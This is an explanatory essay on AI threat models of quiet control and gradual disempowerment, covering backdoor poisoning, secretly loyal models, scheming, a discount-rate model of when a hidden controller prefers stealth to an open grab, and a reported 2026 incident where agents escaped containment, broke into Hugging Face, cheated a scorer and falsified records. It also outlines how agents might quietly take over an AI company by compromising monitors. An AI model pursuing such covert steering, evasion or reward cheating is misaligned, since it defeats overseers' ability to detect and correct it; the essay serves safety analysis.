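# AI threat models in which the harm is quiet control, not a visible failure

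## What does it mean for a smoothly running system to be a threat?

Quiet control means that a person or an AI steers a system without authorisation while the system keeps meeting its ordinary performance targets. Most research on AI risk deals with visible failures, such as a chatbot explaining how to make a weapon, an agent deleting a company's database, or a model copying itself to a server it isn't allowed to use. Under quiet control, the service runs and people get what they asked for. The harm is that an unauthorised party decides what the system is working towards.

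A related concern is drift without a controller, in which humans gradually lose influence though no person or AI is directing this. From outside, it can look the same as quiet control, but it calls for a different remedy because there is no culprit to find and stop.

Both ideas are easier to examine as threat models. A threat model is a short account of who might cause harm, what they want, what they can do, and what others lose if they succeed. Computer security specialists rely on these accounts to decide which defences are worth paying for. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) similarly sorts attacks on machine learning by the attacker's goal, capabilities (such as control over some of the training data or the model itself), and knowledge of the system, and by whether the attack comes during training or after release.

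### Events and conditions

Most threat models end in a harmful event with a definite start, end and location. In December 2025, a coding agent at Amazon Web Services, the cloud computing company, deleted and rebuilt a live production environment to fix a routine bug, and the service went down for 13 hours. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026), a study of how outsiders might detect AI systems operating beyond human control, uses the case to show how trouble can arise after a system has passed its tests. An engineer can state when the outage began, when it ended and which machines it affected.

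A standing condition is an ongoing harm, often small for each person, with no clear start or end. In *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) give the example of an institution that repeatedly relies on similar AI recommendations, so that a bias in its decisions becomes entrenched across many cases while each output stays acceptable. They also warn against separating standing conditions too sharply from events, because a long trajectory may contain recognisable incidents and accumulated effects may contribute to a later catastrophe. That seems right, and a leaked email can quickly turn a standing condition into a news story.

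The usual tools of safety work suit events better than quiet control. Incident reporting means collecting accounts of harms, and sometimes of near misses, in company files, public databases or filings to a regulator, though laws differ on what counts as an incident. Disruption metrics measure interrupted service, using figures such as downtime, error rate and recovery time. Examples include the 13 hours at Amazon and a target of 95% uptime, meaning that equipment stays within set operating conditions 95% of the time. Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a system misbehave to find its faults, usually before release.

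### An invented example

In a hypothetical example, a large public purchasing office uses an AI to rank bids from two suppliers, A and B, for its routine contracts. Their bids are comparable in price and quality, so each supplier's fair share is 50%. The AI ranks them in 1,000 contract decisions a week, and A gets 51% of the contracts.

That comes to 510 contracts for A and 490 for B. Ten contracts a week have moved from B to A, or 520 a year. No deadline slips, and any single award would hold up in an audit, because the bids were close and a careful official might have chosen either one. This pattern is called a tilt, a small, persistent bias in many decisions that each look acceptable alone. B's owners are worse off, but they could not show that any particular award should have been theirs.

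### A breach with no downtime

Information security traditionally protects three properties, known as the security triad. *Identifying and Protecting Assets Against Ransomware and Other Destructive Events* (Cawthra, Ekstrom and colleagues, 2020) describes them as confidentiality (only authorised people see or disclose the information), integrity (nobody improperly alters or destroys it) and availability (people can get it when they need it). The breach in the purchasing office is of integrity, while confidentiality and availability are intact.

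This is an unusual integrity breach, however, because the traditional definition looks for an altered record and there may not be one. The bids are authentic and the scores are the ones the model produced. NIST's definition for machine learning fits better. It describes an integrity violation as deliberate interference that makes a system "misperform against its intended objectives" and produce outputs that serve the attacker. Here the intended objective was fair awards, but the office measured only whether awards were on time. An attacker can therefore make the awards unfair without affecting that measurement.

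NIST treats integrity and availability as separate attacker goals, with separate methods. Targeted poisoning and backdoor poisoning can both work without slowing the system down. In targeted poisoning, an attacker who controls part of the training data aims to change the model's output on a few chosen cases. In backdoor poisoning, the attacker trains the model to respond to a hidden pattern and then places that pattern in later inputs. Someone at supplier A might arrange for a certain phrase to raise a bid's score, and then use the phrase only in bids that were already close.

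The definition of quiet control also depends on authority. NIST uses a definition of information security from US federal law that covers protection from "unauthorized access, use, disclosure, disruption, modification, or destruction". The list includes unauthorised use separately from disruption, and such use can go on for years without disrupting anything. The tilt is a breach only if whoever set it had no right to. If the legislature had told the office to give a slight preference to A, perhaps as a small local firm, the same 51% would be public policy.

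### Who is steering?

The 51% has at least three possible explanations.

In the first, an engineer at the firm that built the ranking model takes money from A and poisons the training data. The AI is a tool and the threat actor is human, so Bollinger and colleagues class such cases as malicious use and exclude them from their study. Many definitions of AI loss of control exclude them too. The one in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the science by an international group of experts, requires AI systems to operate outside of *anyone's* control, and the engineer's model is under someone's control. The report allows that a person might direct an AI to undermine human control, out of malice or conviction. But a bribed engineer whose product still works is mostly a matter for security staff and auditors.

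In the second, the model has an aim of its own, and awards to A happen to serve it. The report calls an AI misaligned when it tends to behave in ways that conflict with what its developers, its users or society intend. This definition is wide enough to cover a model that favours A only because A's bids use longer words. That model is biased, but it isn't steering anything. Quiet control by an AI needs a hidden objective, an aim that the model pursues without disclosing it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* uses the word "scheming" for the full-blown case: "Covert pursuit of misaligned goals while maintaining appearances of alignment".

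*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to distinguish a bias from a controller. It defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, where the goals would not come about anyway without action. This requires a working loop of sensing the situation, deciding, intervening and sensing again. On this account, an AI can set goals if its behaviour is sufficiently goal-directed, whether or not it is conscious. If a model favours A over B only because A's staff use longer words, its bias involves no such loop. It would stop favouring A if B's staff started using longer words too, whereas a model steering towards A would find another reason to prefer it.

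In the third explanation, nobody wants the tilt. Officials who used to read both bids start to accept the ranking. A's staff learn what kind of prose scores well. Last year's awards go back into the training data as evidence that A is reliable, and A's share gradually rises to 51%. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) describes this general pattern as passive loss of control, in which people delegate important decisions to AI systems because of competitive pressure and strong trust in the results. In active loss of control, the AI's own behaviour circumvents or opposes human oversight. Either kind can be quiet or visible. A model with a hidden objective, for example, counts as active even if every contract goes out on time.

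On a larger scale, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists a route to loss of control in which AI systems gradually gain economic, cultural and governmental influence. No AI has to seize that influence. Chin and colleagues similarly note that people can lose control without any AI gaining it. They add that control is always relative to a person or group and to a particular goal. The purchasing office can have full control over whether it awards 1,000 contracts a week on time and have lost control over whether it awards them fairly. Its managers would probably notice only whether the contracts were on time.

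Real cases will sometimes be hard to classify. Bollinger and colleagues develop two threat models, one of which they call institutional compromise. In it, an AI agent that an institution has legitimately deployed optimises beyond its intended parameters. They consider this the nearer-term priority because it requires only capabilities that AI systems already have. But "optimises beyond" could describe a hidden objective or plain drift. They also found, across their interviews and literature review, that operators check a useful agent's output less critically over time and end up giving it authority they never meant to give. Where that has happened, operators would be equally inattentive whether or not the model had a hidden objective.

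### Preparation or the whole harm

Quiet control may be a step towards open harm. Supplier A might want its extra ten contracts a week only until B goes out of business and A can double its prices. A misaligned AI might keep a service running well while it gathers permissions and trust, then act against its operators once they can no longer stop it. Quiet control may also be the final goal, with A content to keep winning 51% of the contracts indefinitely. The AI researcher Paul Christiano outlined both kinds of future in 2019.

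The preparatory kind fits what Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, call suspended loss of control, in which a harmful outcome will come at some future point but has not come yet, for instance because an AI system is still accumulating resources. They call loss of control a "creeping problem" in this connection, since it may be hard to say when control was lost. Drift can also lead to an open failure, without anyone preparing it. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes gradual loss of control as a build-up of smaller disruptions that weakens a society's resilience until a critical event triggers a catastrophe.

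The distinction affects what one has to prove. If quiet control is said to be preparation, the claim predicts an event, and time will eventually provide evidence for or against it. Anyone who claims that quiet control is the whole harm must instead show that the standing condition is already bad. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) finds that some writers on AI count loss of control as a harm in itself, while others count only its consequences. The contract example involves harm on either view, because B's owners lose money. With drift in a society where services keep improving, it may be much harder to identify anyone who is worse off.

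### How bad, and how hard to stop

Stix and colleagues grade loss-of-control scenarios by severity and persistence. Severity is how many people a scenario affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to stop the AI from doing more damage and to halt the process it has already set off. There are three grades. Deviation causes some harm and is relatively easy to contain. Bounded loss of control causes great damage and is difficult, but possible, to contain. Strict loss of control is permanent and as severe as can be, with human extinction as the main case. The border between Deviation and Bounded loss of control is about $1.4 billion of economic damage, a figure they adapt from a US government risk assessment.

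A tilt fits this scheme badly. If the average contract in the example is worth $50,000, the contracts that move to A are worth $26 million a year. At that rate, their total value would take more than fifty years to reach $1.4 billion, and counting their full value as damage is far too generous, since the office still gets its goods. By cost, the tilt is only a Deviation, but it is hard to contain because nobody knows it is happening. The taxonomy has no name for this combination of low severity and high persistence.

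That corner is empty because of the method, so it is not evidence that cases of low severity and high persistence are rare. Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works and found only 12 scenarios concrete enough to plot. For each scenario they used one estimate of economic damage for both axes, so severity and persistence could not differ. They acknowledge this, argue that the two are nearly equivalent for those 12 scenarios, and list cases of low severity and high persistence among the questions for future research. They also set human disempowerment aside as too uncertain. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) gives some support for keeping the axes separate, noting that even futures in which people can never regain control would differ in how bad they are.

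When the harm is hidden, persistence needs to be assessed separately before and after discovery, since a tilt can be very hard to stop before anyone finds it and trivial to stop afterwards. The assessments of the three variants below are rough judgements, and nobody has measured them.

| Who steers | Severity | Persistence before discovery | Persistence after discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| A human adversary | Low in one office | High | Low: the office replaces the model and dismisses the culprit |
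| A misaligned AI | Low while it stays quiet, with no clear upper limit if it is preparing an open move | High | Uncertain: the AI may resist correction, and its replacement may share the objective |
| No one | Small for each person, possibly large in total | Moderate, as nobody is hiding anything | High where people have come to depend on the system |

Severity also depends on how widely the model is used. If 1,000 offices of this size ran the same tilted model, the contracts that moved would be worth $26 billion a year, far above the $1.4 billion line, and each office would still see only its own ten a week.

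## Why would an adversary or a misaligned AI keep things running well?

Supplier A could ask its bribed engineer for all 1,000 contracts a week instead of 510. The office would notice within days, drop the model and call the police. If A settles for 510, it might collect its extra ten contracts a week for years. The general argument for quiet control works the same way and has three premises:

1. An open move provokes a response, and early on the response can still work.
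2. A useful system gains influence.
3. Once people depend on a system, removing it is costly.

If all three premises hold, a patient controller, whether a human adversary or a misaligned AI, does better to keep the service running, at least until removing the controller would do unacceptable harm. None of the premises is far-fetched, but each has exceptions, and the conclusion depends heavily on the controller being patient.

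### Open moves provoke a response

Writers on AI risk have long described a "treacherous turn", in which an AI behaves well while it is weak and attacks once it is strong enough to win. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Why the most dangerous mind in history wouldn't kill us first*, deals with the time in between, when the AI still runs on hardware that people can switch off. The post argues that an early attack would provoke the strongest human response while that response could still succeed, so the AI would do better to work its way into power grids, markets and logistics, which people would keep using because they worked.

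The author overstates the case by calling quiet expansion nearly certain to succeed. A hidden controller risks exposure every year, and even a small yearly risk becomes a large one over enough years. The author guesses that the vulnerable period would last weeks or months, and concedes that the argument fails if an AI goes from human level to vastly superhuman in hours, since such an AI would have no need to wait.

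The premise also assumes that somebody can respond. A head of government who controls the police has much less reason to hide than a bribed engineer, who has reason to fear them.

### Usefulness earns influence

The second part of Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) argues that training may select AIs that do their jobs well in order to gain influence. Developers train a model by searching over a huge number of policies, or ways of behaving, and keeping those that score well. Some of these policies may seek influence for its own sake, and they would also score well because doing the job well is a good way to gain influence. Developers therefore can't tell from a high score which kind of policy they have.

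Christiano finds it very plausible that influence-seeking would arise by default, though he doesn't claim to know how often training would produce influence-seekers. Many different goals would lead a system to seek influence, while only a narrow range would match what developers intend, which suggests that influence-seekers could be common. But training changes successful policies gradually, so a model may already be doing roughly the right thing before it is sophisticated enough to benefit from seeking influence. These are judgements, and the essay includes no experiment to support them.

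Screening for influence-seekers could backfire. If developers give more responsibility to systems that seem nice and straightforward, seeming nice becomes the best strategy for any system seeking responsibility. Christiano compares attempts to suppress such systems to an immune system, and says they work only while the suppressor understands more than the influence-seeker.

Christiano expects influence-seekers to start by making money for their owners, giving sensible-looking policy advice so that people consult them more, and trying to make people happy. An honest system would do the same things, so good service is no reason to suspect anyone, even though Christiano's argument predicts it.

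### Dependence makes removal costly

After five years of using its ranking model, the purchasing office may have no officials left who can compare two bids by hand. If it then discovers that the rankings are biased, it has to either keep using them or award contracts late.

Christiano describes the same problem for a whole society. People could protect themselves against many automated systems failing together only by depending on them less, which might be very expensive. As long as society could recover from such a failure, influence-seeking systems gain by behaving well. Once it could not, they gain more by securing influence over whatever follows the breakdown. Christiano thinks the breakdown would probably come during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. He also describes how, without any open catastrophe, leaders could discover one day that the institutions they nominally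 command no longer follow orders.

People may get little warning of this. Christiano points out that if they are good at stopping small failures, they may never see a medium-sized one, and without a clear warning they may not agree to expensive precautions.

However, the office depends on having bids ranked, not necessarily by this model. If a competitor sells an honest model that does the job as well, the office can switch. Dependence protects a controller only if switching is hard in itself, buyers can't tell an honest model from a tilted one, or the competing models share the fault.

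### Bandits and secret loyalties

In his 1993 article "Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development", the economist Mancur Olson gave the classic account of why a thief might want his victims to prosper. A roving bandit passes through a village once and takes everything. A stationary bandit settles there, keeps other bandits out and takes a share of each harvest. He earns more when the villagers produce more, so he leaves them enough to make work worthwhile and may even pay for order and public works. He is still robbing the villagers, but they are better off than they would be under roving bandits.

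Unlike a quiet controller, Olson's bandit rules openly, so the villagers know who takes their grain and how much. He limits his take mainly because heavy taxes discourage work, while a hidden controller must also worry about getting caught. Supplier A also doesn't have to invest in the office's prosperity, as long as it leaves the delivery figures alone.

A human adversary could gain the same position inside an AI system by making a model secretly loyal to them. In their 2025 report *AI-Enabled Coups*, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought discussed such secret loyalties as one way a small group might use AI to seize power. They were particularly worried that a secretly loyal model might help build its successors and pass the loyalty on.

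*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon et al., 2026) defines a secretly loyal model as one that advances a specific actor's interests without disclosure to operators, auditors or users. It calls this actor the principal, who might be a hostile state or an executive at an AI company. The LessWrong post *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* (2026) uses a slightly different definition, in which the model conceals its loyalty from every other legitimate actor, including the developer. If the principal runs the company that made the model, people may disagree about whether the principal had the authority to steer it. Even with that authority, the principal would have no right to decide the purchasing office's awards.

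Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, a summary of the paper by Kwon and colleagues, describes how loyalties vary in what activates them and in what the model then does. In the narrowest, a fixed trigger sets off a fixed action, as when a certain phrase raises a bid's score. In the broadest, the model judges for itself when and how to help its principal. A broad loyalty suits quiet control better because the model could help A only in close contests and stop when an auditor starts asking questions.

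There is fairly good evidence that such things are possible. Kwon and colleagues report that people can already train secret loyalties into open-weight models (which anyone can download and modify) and that these loyalties evade black-box auditing, in which the auditor sees only inputs and outputs. They also report that a deployed frontier model systematically consulted one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. This is the closest example here to a real-world case, but it doesn't prove a secret loyalty. By the definition, as Forethought summarizes it, someone must have caused the loyalty on purpose, and a model could pick up such a habit by accident.

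### A small model of the choice

This model uses invented numbers for illustration. Suppose a controller can either make an open grab, worth 1 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails, or quietly take an amount x every year until someone discovers it. The controller discounts future gains at a yearly rate r, so with r = 0.05 a gain next year is worth about 5% less than the same gain today.

The victims discover the controller at a rate of cx² a year, where x is the controller's take and c measures how well the victims watch. Doubling the take quadruples that rate. The square has a rough statistical justification, because an auditor needs about four times as many decisions to detect a bias half as large.

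The quiet income shrinks in value for two reasons, discounting and the risk that it ends. A steady income is worth the yearly amount divided by the total rate of shrinkage, so the value of quiet control is

V = x / (r + cx²)

Taking more raises both the numerator and the denominator of the fraction. The value peaks where the discovery rate equals the discount rate, so cx² = r and x = √(r/c). With r = 0.05 and c = 20, the best take is 0.05 a year, and V is 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.05) = 0.5. A controller that takes 0.20 a year faces a discovery rate of 0.80, which lowers V to about 0.24. One that takes 0.01 a year gets about 0.19.

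The open grab is worth 1 multiplied by its chance of success. It therefore beats quiet control when that chance exceeds one half. Other circumstances move the threshold:

| Situation | Best yearly take | Value of quiet control | Open grab pays if its chance of success exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient controller (r = 0.05) | 0.05 | 0.50 | 50% |
| Impatient controller (r = 0.20) | 0.10 | 0.25 | 25% |
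| Patient, but the office replaces its model about once a year | 0.23 | 0.11 | 11% |
| Patient, with a rival already taking 0.05 from the same system | 0.07 | 0.21 | 21% |

Impatience makes waiting less valuable. In Olson's account, a ruler who expects to fall soon goes back to seizing whatever he can, like a roving bandit. Imminent replacement has the same effect because the income is likely to end sooner (the table adds a replacement rate of 1 a year to r). This is why inheritance matters so much in the work on secret loyalties. If the next model shares the loyalty, replacement no longer ends the income, and the controller again has reason to be patient.

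Rival controllers do each other more harm. In the table's model, the office cleans up the whole system if it discovers either controller, so each one endangers both by taking more. Each controller's best reply is always to take a little more than its rival, so the amounts never settle. By the time each takes 0.10 a year, quiet control is worth only about 0.12 to either of them. In FlipIt, a game that security researchers use to study stealthy takeovers, a defender competes with an attacker.

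The model makes two simplifications that bias it in opposite directions. It assumes a constant discovery rate, which overstates the value of quiet control, because real auditors accumulate evidence and should get better at spotting an old bias. It also treats the choice as final, although a controller could wait now and grab later. If its chances of a successful grab are improving, as Christiano expects when dependence grows, waiting is worth more than 0.5 and the controller will hold out for better than even odds. Nobody knows realistic values of c, so the model shows only the direction of each factor's effect.

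### The agent incidents of 2026

By September 2026, AI agents had escaped the software environments meant to contain them in three major incidents, according to the technology site Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026). The best documented began inside OpenAI. During tests of hacking ability, agents got around the controls that isolated them and broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

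The agents were mostly trying to pass their test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) lists persistence on seemingly impossible tasks among the incident's causes, along with cheating for reward, unauthorised communication and agents' tendency to adopt one another's goals. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on a message board they had improvised.

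Three investigators from METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days between them at OpenAI. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimate that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents had already found a way to produce correct answers by cheating, but they wrongly believed the automated scorer would check how they had got them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

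OpenAI's timeline supports the premise that open moves provoke a response. In late May an internal team saw an agent using the message board and gaining internet access it wasn't supposed to have. This had interrupted nothing, and it led to no effective action for about seven weeks. The leaders who handled the later security response didn't know how significant it was. By July 4, however, heavy agent activity had knocked out an internal service, and OpenAI opened a security incident the next day. It rebuilt the service, and agents had a new message board by July 8. The company uncovered the full intrusion only after an alert on July 19.

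OpenAI eventually quarantined the model chiefly responsible, paused reinforcement learning (training by reward) on its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold. *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) lists inquiries by a US Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general. An AI that wanted to keep its position would have had good reason to avoid provoking this response.

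The agents did try to hide some of what they were doing. At least 20% of agents in the investigators' dataset showed a clear interest in tampering with records of their own actions, and about 7% of the transcripts contained false entries, all small in scale. In the cases Wijk and colleagues examined, the agents' written reasoning about tampering always concerned the automated scorer, not people. Greenblatt (2026), summarizing the investigation, adds that agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans.

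Under the incentive model, an agent whose work ends within days would behave roughly this way. Such an agent is extremely impatient, since influence next year does nothing for its score today. The model fits less well with the finding that some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group, and that one passed its work to another agent with the same task and a larger budget. A group whose projects outlast its members could have a longer time horizon than any single agent in it.

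People who study AI alignment tend to see the incident as a warning about the next one. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026) writes that the agents put little effort into stealth or long-term planning, but thinks they easily could have if they had focused on fooling human investigators instead of the scorer. The post describes how agents could go on to gain quiet control of an AI company. They would establish a hidden deployment inside it, compromise the systems meant to catch them, and bring newer and more capable models into the group while staff hand over more and more of the work. Cotra expected frontier agents to be capable of the first step within about six months of August 2026. The incident doesn't settle whether they would want to take it.

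Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, treat the incidents as primarily a security problem. They think that known methods of controlling agents would have prevented the Hugging Face attack, and that companies' extra money is likely to do more good spent on control than on alignment. They also think the incidents support their view that dangerous abilities develop gradually enough for people to react. The agents' behaviour became public while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and "incompetent at hiding their traces", and people reacted fiercely to fairly small harms. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions.

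OpenAI's later tests partly support their reading. The company found that the setup it uses for ChatGPT customers could reduce the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. It also found that its current monitors, which read an agent's written reasoning, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. Neither protection was running at the time. Nguyen and colleagues argue on similar grounds that talk of "rogue" agents distracts from decisions that managers made.

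Both camps accept that these agents were bad at hiding, and their disagreement about quiet control is mainly about future agents. If later agents keep writing down their reasoning and companies read it, early attempts at quiet control should be clumsy enough to catch, as Kapoor and Narayanan expect. Many alignment researchers expect agents to learn to reason covertly, in which case the monitors that look good in hindsight would lose much of their value. The sample is also skewed, because an agent that hid well would not appear in it. *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) lists breaking into systems and breaking out of containment as things AI agents have already done. It lists infiltration by an AI acting as an insider, which comes closest to quiet control, as still hypothetical.

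### A threat whose success looks like nothing

*Why the most dangerous mind in history wouldn't kill us first* accepts that if an AI's strategy of stealth succeeded, there would be no visible sign of it. The world would keep working, a little more smoothly than before, as it seems to now. The paper doesn't suggest that such an AI already exists. Still, a sceptic could fairly object that a theory which predicts an ordinary day can never be proved wrong, and that conspiracy theories have the same structure.

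The objection is right that a lack of evidence can't count in favour of quiet control, even if the theory explains that lack. An observation supports a hypothesis only if it is more likely when the hypothesis is true than when it is false, and a day without visible problems is at least as likely with no hidden controller as with one.

A year without a discovery is slight evidence against a hidden controller. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that someone is quietly steering the purchasing office's model. In the illustration above, a patient controller has about a 5% chance of exposure each year. The chance of a year with no discovery is therefore about 95% if there is such a controller and, ignoring false alarms, 100% if there isn't. By Bayes' rule, the auditor's estimate should fall from 10% to about 9.6% after one such year and to about 4% after twenty. For the greedy controller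 that takes 0.20 a year, a single year without a discovery would bring the estimate from 10% to below 5%. But if nobody audits the awards, the lack of a discovery is almost no evidence either way.

A specific claim of quiet control is easier to test than a general one. No search could refute the claim that some AI system, somewhere, is under quiet control, although one good case would confirm it. But if the claim is that this office's model gives A an unfair extra ten contracts a week, an auditor can look for payments from A to the engineer, or for altered training data. The auditor can also run a perturbation test, which means deliberately disturbing the system to see whether something counteracts the change. This can help distinguish a controller from a plain bias. We would expect different findings from these checks under quiet control than under plain bias, so the results can count heavily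 for or against quiet control. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack had evidence of this kind, because the agents often stated outright in their written reasoning that they aimed to fool the scorer.

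## Can people lose control when nobody is steering, and is that harm if life improves?

Those checks would find little if nobody is steering. In the third explanation of the purchasing office's 51%, for example, officials came to trust the ranking. Several researchers think whole societies could lose control in a similar way. A sceptic might doubt that people would let this happen, or accept that they would but ask why it is bad if everyone gets richer.

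### Getting what you can measure

The first part of Christiano's *What failure looks like* describes a failure that doesn't depend on influence-seeking AIs. Christiano starts by observing that trial and error works well on goals that people can measure easily over a short time. A campaign that wants Bob to vote for Alice can test many messages and keep the ones that work. But it can't use the same method to help Bob work out whether Alice would help create the society he wants, because no quick test shows whether he got it right. Machine learning is trial and error on a huge scale, so Christiano expects it to improve persuasion much faster than understanding.

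A measurable goal is usually a proxy for something harder to measure. Police forces count reported crimes because they can't count all crimes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that preventing a burglary costs a police force $5,000, while discouraging a victim from reporting one costs $500. With a million dollars, the force can prevent 200 burglaries or discourage 2,000 reports. A human police chief might never think of discouraging victims, or might be ashamed to do it. A system that searches for the cheapest way to cut reports will find this method, though nobody intended any harm.

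Christiano expects proxies to diverge from what people want in this way across society. Companies would pursue profit until that mostly meant manipulating consumers and capturing regulators. When investors tried to do something useful with their profits, their advisers would manipulate them into thinking they had succeeded. For a while people would notice such problems and choose better proxies. As the system grew more complex, fixing these problems would become too hard for human reasoning, so people would leave that to trial and error too, again aimed at an easily measured goal.

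People might never agree on when things went wrong. Many would sense that something was off, and some would push for reform, mostly in the wrong direction. Countries that slowed down sharply would fall behind. People really would get richer for a while, and the process would look a lot like ordinary corporate lobbying, so well-informed people would disagree in good faith about whether things were going well. Looking prosperous is also one of the easily measured goals, so prosperity is weak evidence that all is well.

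Christiano's claim that people eventually become unable to repair their proxies is the doubtful step in his argument. People have long replaced bad proxies, and AI might help them do it faster. His argument requires the repairs to fall permanently behind, and he offers little support for this beyond the growing complexity of the system.

### When institutions stop needing people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) asks why economies, cultures and states serve people as well as they do. One reason is that people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. A more important reason, the paper argues, is that these institutions can't run without human work and thought, so they have to keep people alive and reasonably cooperative. This dependence is easy to overlook because every society so far has had it. If AI can do the work instead, institutions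 lose that reason to look after people. Deliberate steering weakens too, since a strike achieves little when the employer doesn't need the strikers.

In the United States, consumer spending is about 70% of GDP, and about 60% of GDP has gone to pay for labour for over a century. Companies sell coffee to people because people have money, which most of them earn by working. A company that replaces its staff with cheaper and faster AI gains an advantage, so its competitors have to do the same. People then have less reason to train for jobs that may disappear, which makes them easier to replace. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) adds that teams of people and AIs might outcompete people working alone even if the teams' output fits human values less well.

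Culture used to have a similar safeguard. Beliefs that ruined their followers tended to die out with them, which limited how harmful a culture could become. AIs that write, recommend and even consume cultural works could keep such beliefs going without human followers. The paper's early example is Sydney, a volatile and sometimes hostile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts entered the training data of later models, and a few lines of prompting could then bring out similar behaviour in other companies' models. The paper acknowledges that the harm was small.

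States need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, all of whom can refuse to cooperate. Kulveit and colleagues compare an automated state to a rentier state, which lives on income such as oil revenue and tends to answer less to its citizens because it doesn't need their taxes. Automating the army would also remove the chance that soldiers refuse to fire on a crowd. The rentier state is probably the best real-world evidence in the paper, but it shows only a tendency. Norway has large oil revenues and remains a stable democracy, perhaps because it was already democratic when it found the oil. Today's democracies would also have their institutions in place before AI took over the work.

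Kulveit and colleagues argue that the economy, culture and the state can't be relied on to keep each other in check. Suppose a state taxed AI companies and gave the money to people who had lost their jobs. Citizens who once funded the state would now depend on it, so it would gain leverage over them just as it came to need them less. AI companies, meanwhile, could spend their growing profits on lobbying against the tax. The paper notes that tobacco companies used their money for decades to influence both laws and public attitudes. The links between economy, culture and state can therefore easily work against people, even if each AI does exactly what its owner asks.

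The paper distinguishes absolute from relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs, for instance because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. In relative disempowerment, they stay comfortable but lose their share of influence. Suppose people start with all of an economy's income, and their income then grows by 3% a year while the economy grows by 10%. Their income rises every year and after fifty years is more than four times what it was, but their share of the total has fallen below 4%.

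### Decline that ends in a crash

Gradual decline can also involve serious disruptions. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes decisive risk, the risk of an abrupt catastrophe such as a takeover by a superintelligent AI, from accumulative risk. In the second type, smaller disruptions such as cyberattacks, disinformation, mass surveillance and lost jobs weaken a society until some trigger causes an irreversible collapse.

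Accumulative risk is largely a series of discrete events, most of which people would notice, followed by a much larger one. Anyone who keeps good records of AI incidents therefore has a fair chance of seeing it coming. Relative disempowerment, by contrast, can proceed while services improve and may never end in a crash.

That chance is smaller if the weakness builds up between incidents. Kate Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, compares accumulative risk to a financial crisis. Decades of deregulation led banks to hold smaller cash reserves. A bank that ran short could borrow from another, so its troubles didn't prompt stricter rules, and the system stayed robust until reserves fell below a tipping point. Central banks now use stress tests to estimate how a bank would cope with a sudden shock. Vredenburgh wants researchers to develop ways to measure how vulnerable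 social systems are to AI.

### Would people let it happen?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues and Kasirzadeh both describe a society sliding towards catastrophe "without meaningful opposition", where feedback only makes matters worse. Real societies react, and they react to what people believe is happening as much as to what is happening. In a bank run, customers can ruin a sound bank because they think it is about to fail. Fear of losing control to AI could likewise cause a political upheaval, which Jedlička calls a social singularity, well before AI controlled anything.

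This is a good objection to the idea that the decline would be smooth. It is a weaker objection to the idea of decline itself, because Kulveit and colleagues give reasons why resistance might fail. Countries that hold back fall behind those that don't, and a state with advanced AI might stop protests before they started. Nobody in this debate has a way to estimate how strong the resistance would be.

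A post on the Alignment Forum, *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, argues that people would keep their means of influence. If wages disappeared, income would flow to whoever owned capital, and the owners would be human. AIs could invest the money for them, and governments could tax anything the AIs themselves earned at over 50%. Only dozens of people would run the most powerful states and AI companies, and truthful superintelligent assistants could warn them of a coming disaster and help them agree on how to avoid it. The author guesses that all humans losing power even though alignment is solved is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misalignment.

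That is a large concession because, as the post notes, only a small fraction of people would own much capital. So everyone else could still lose influence gradually, without anyone trying to take it.

One of the paper's authors replied in the comments on *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that formal power often isn't real power. British officials still collect taxes in the king's name, but the king has almost no say in how the government spends them. AIs working for a government would similarly serve the government as an institution, whatever its nominal leaders wanted. If they served one person instead, such as a president, a republic would become a personal dictatorship, and other people would fight that. Shareholders' property is only as secure as the state that enforces it. The critic answered, correctly, that property already depends completely on the state. But today's state also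 depends on its taxpayers, and Kulveit and colleagues expect that dependence to weaken.

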